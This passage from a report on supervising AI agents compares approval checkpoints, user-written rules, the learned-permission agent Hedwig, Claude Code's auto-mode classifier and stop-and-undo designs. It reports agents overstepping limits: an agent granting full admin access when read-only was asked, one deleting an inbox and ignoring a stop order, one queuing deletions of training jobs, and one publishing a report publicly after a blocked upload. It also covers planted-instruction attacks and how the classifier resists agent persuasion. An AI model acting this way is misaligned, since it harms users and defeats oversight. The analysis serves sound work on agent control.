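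These savings are probably larger than users would see in practice, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the shopping agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so about a third of its eight-step runs would have no mistakes. In those runs, a checkpoint only takes up time. Such runs become more common as the agent becomes more reliable.

The model also counts a second of the agent's time as a second of the user's. This suited participants who sat and waited, but a user who goes to lunch loses little if the agent has to redo some work while she is out. A checkpoint may delay her more, because the agent stops until she returns.

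The model also assumes that users judge correctly at each checkpoint, so once a user confirms a step, it treats all earlier steps as correct. But in the first study, participants missed an existing mistake in five of 40 runs. If the invoice owner confirms the sorted folders without noticing the misplaced invoice, the schedule won't direct her back to it.

This model places checkpoints based only on time, so it gives no extra weight to actions that the user can't undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a checkpoint before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the invoice job, the agent would then stop before emailing the paper merchant, even if stopping there saved no time.

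### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid some interruptions by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 participants in the simulated day of email, travel and errands. They first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The software then applied their rules to the same 18 actions that the other groups supervised, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks.

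| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They blocked significantly fewer than people who approved every action, but the difference from automated review was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time compared with approving every action, although the saving might build up over more days because people write the rules only once.

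The rules blocked few unwanted actions because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In total, the agent proposed 245 unwanted actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules left the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants therefore explicitly approved 90% of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

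"Ask" may have been popular because the categories were broad. A rule about spending covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass she hadn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have suited both. But breadth doesn't fully explain the choices, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were unwanted and "never" would have blocked them without disrupting the day's tasks. When they wrote the rule, participants couldn't have known that both actions would be unwanted, and they may have thought it prudent to keep the decision open.

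It is harder to explain why they then approved so many unwanted actions. They allowed 67% of those they were asked about, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action and 46% with automated review. Part of the gap could be because their "never" rules had already removed requests they would have refused. But even if we count all 31 of those as refusals and the 15 automatic actions as approvals, the share allowed is still 60%.

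The way Yan recruited participants doesn't seem to explain it either. Most of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap in blocking was slightly larger among participants assigned at random. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, though the study did not test this and Yan does not explain the higher approval rate.

Yan recommends showing users what "ask" will mean in practice, for example by previewing the prompts. Narrower rules might also help, such as allowing messages to one known recipient but asking about new ones. For the invoice owner, "ask before sending" would produce a prompt with the right recipient and sensible wording, which she would probably approve. "Draft emails but never send them" would block sending without a prompt and give her time to check the folders.

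A product also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan set this by hand for the experiment, but also built a separate system in which an AI model classified tools by their consequences. In a simulation with a deliberately difficult set of tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

### Learning when to ask

If people can't easily say in advance when they want an agent to ask them, software might learn this from their decisions. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent that does this. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred to be consulted at key milestones.

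Hedwig keeps strict rules separate from learned preferences. The program enforces a rule such as "never write to this folder" regardless of the model's output. For other actions, it calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Every new decision adjusts the features' weights. Five approvals for one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file, and three denials make it more likely.

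In one demonstration, Hedwig silently went ahead with actions that scored above 0.90. It also went ahead with those that scored between 0.20 and 0.90, but listed them in a summary afterwards. It stopped to ask only when an action scored below 0.20. The developer can inspect these thresholds and withdraw trust from one kind of change without erasing everything Hedwig has learned.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with decisions from two imaginary developers. With the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that an AI judge rated worth a question, plus two others. With the permissive one, it asked four times when the judge called for no question. Claude Code raised only two of the cautious developer's four changes, despite written instructions to consult the developer about such changes. The test left out Claude Code's routine permission prompts.

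This supports putting important limits in the program instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. But Shukla and colleagues ran each test only once, and they gave Hedwig 20 earlier decisions to learn from, which Claude Code did not get. They have not yet tested whether Hedwig helps real developers.

Responsive salience similarly adapts the display, making an agent more or less visible as the context changes. In early tests described in *Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, users disagreed about the best setting, so no single setting would have suited everyone. However, if the software makes an agent less visible because a user keeps ignoring messages, it may be responding to a busy afternoon rather than a lasting preference.

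The objection to learning from approvals is more serious. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a tired user approves everything, Hedwig infers that she wants fewer questions and lets more actions through without asking. She then has fewer chances to refuse an action, so Hedwig gets less evidence that its inference was wrong.

Hedwig takes a 90% approval rate as a sign that a developer wants fewer interruptions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of prompts on average, so a typical user there would pass this threshold whether or not she read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes and whether the changes pass tests, which could help distinguish careful approval from approving without reading. However, Shukla and colleagues did not include a tired developer in their tests.

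Yan's suggestion is safer in this respect. The system could detect repeated approvals, propose a narrow rule and ask the user to confirm it. Users might still accept the rule without much thought, but they would at least see what they were giving up. Software could also give more weight to actions that users later correct or undo, since those changes show that someone has looked at the result.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

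Claude Code's auto mode makes most permission decisions for the user without learning their habits. Anthropic designed it to let the agent read and search files, and edit files within the project, without review. A separate AI model, called the classifier, reviews riskier actions such as running shell commands, fetching web pages and changing files outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines it again with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, which might include instructions planted by an attacker. Its default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending private data outside, weakening security and bypassing review.

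When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent has no interface for asking the user, it stops instead.

Auto mode launched in March 2026 on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). It became the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283. These changes extend a safeguard designed for programmers to people who may never have seen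 a shell command.

One argument for auto mode is that people are poor at detecting dangerous commands in routine prompts. Another is that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and a classifier adds protection for those users. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its employees asked for read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to grant full administrative control of the account, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

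The classifier also rarely blocks harmless actions. Among 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before 20 mistaken blocks returned the user to manual approval.

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

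These figures date from March. Anthropic has since changed the classifier in response to synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That result doesn't show how often the new version misses an overeager agent in ordinary work.

The return to manual approval doesn't protect against these misses, because only blocked actions count towards it. If the classifier allows a harmful action, the user gets no signal. Auto mode also isn't meant to check whether ordinary work is correct. An agent with similar rules could put the merchant's invoice in the March folder without review, because the file stays within the folder the agent is working on. The classifier would probably allow the email too, since the owner had asked for it.

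Other agents use similar combinations of controls. Yan describes OpenAI's Codex as having several approval modes, fixed rules and a sandbox. Codex also has an "Auto-review" mode. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that most ran whole tasks by themselves. Some paused when they lacked something such as login or payment details. These pauses involve the user at a sensitive step, but the agent asks her only to supply the missing details, not to check its work so far.

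Anthropic commissioned a comparison with Codex in which testers planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so nearly all of Claude's resistance came from the models rather than auto mode. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which company's approach to supervision is better, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

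### Stopping and undoing

The less often a design asks for approval, the more it relies on the user being able to stop the agent and repair the damage. Summer Yue, whose agent lost her instruction to wait for approval, noticed something was wrong. But according to Yan, who cites a 2026 report in Fast Company, the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

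A better trace would not have helped Yue much, because she already knew what the agent was doing and that she didn't want it. A stop order typed into the chat, like her earlier instruction to wait, works only if the model reads and obeys it. A stop button should instead act on the program that carries out the agent's actions, so that the program refuses every further request as soon as the user presses the button.

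The button also has to cancel queued work. In another of Anthropic's internal examples, an agent had tried to shut down processes on about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress. The classifier caught this in time. If a person had been monitoring the agent instead, a button that stopped only the current command would have left the deletions in the queue.

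Even an immediate stop can't reverse what an agent has already done, but making its actions reversible protects users who are slow to react or aren't watching. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second and the user takes 30 seconds to notice and press the stop button. She loses 60 emails if the deletion is permanent, but none if the agent can only move emails to a bin from which she can restore them.

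Auto mode already relies on reversibility to some extent. Anthropic lets agents edit project files without review partly because programmers can inspect the changes with version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project. Work not yet saved there is easier to lose, so the classifier checks for it before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible when deciding whether to ask.

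For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with an option to undo the action afterwards. A similar delay could help with email if the program held each message before sending it. The invoice agent, for example, could leave its message to the paper merchant in the outbox until the end of the day. The owner could then return from lunch, see the warning about the misplaced invoice and cancel the email. A ten-second countdown would have expired while she was out.

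An agent that is stopped from taking one action may pursue the same goal in another way. In a third case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems let users say whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach. If the owner cancels the email because the invoice was never missing, the agent shouldn't contact the merchant through the merchant's website form instead.
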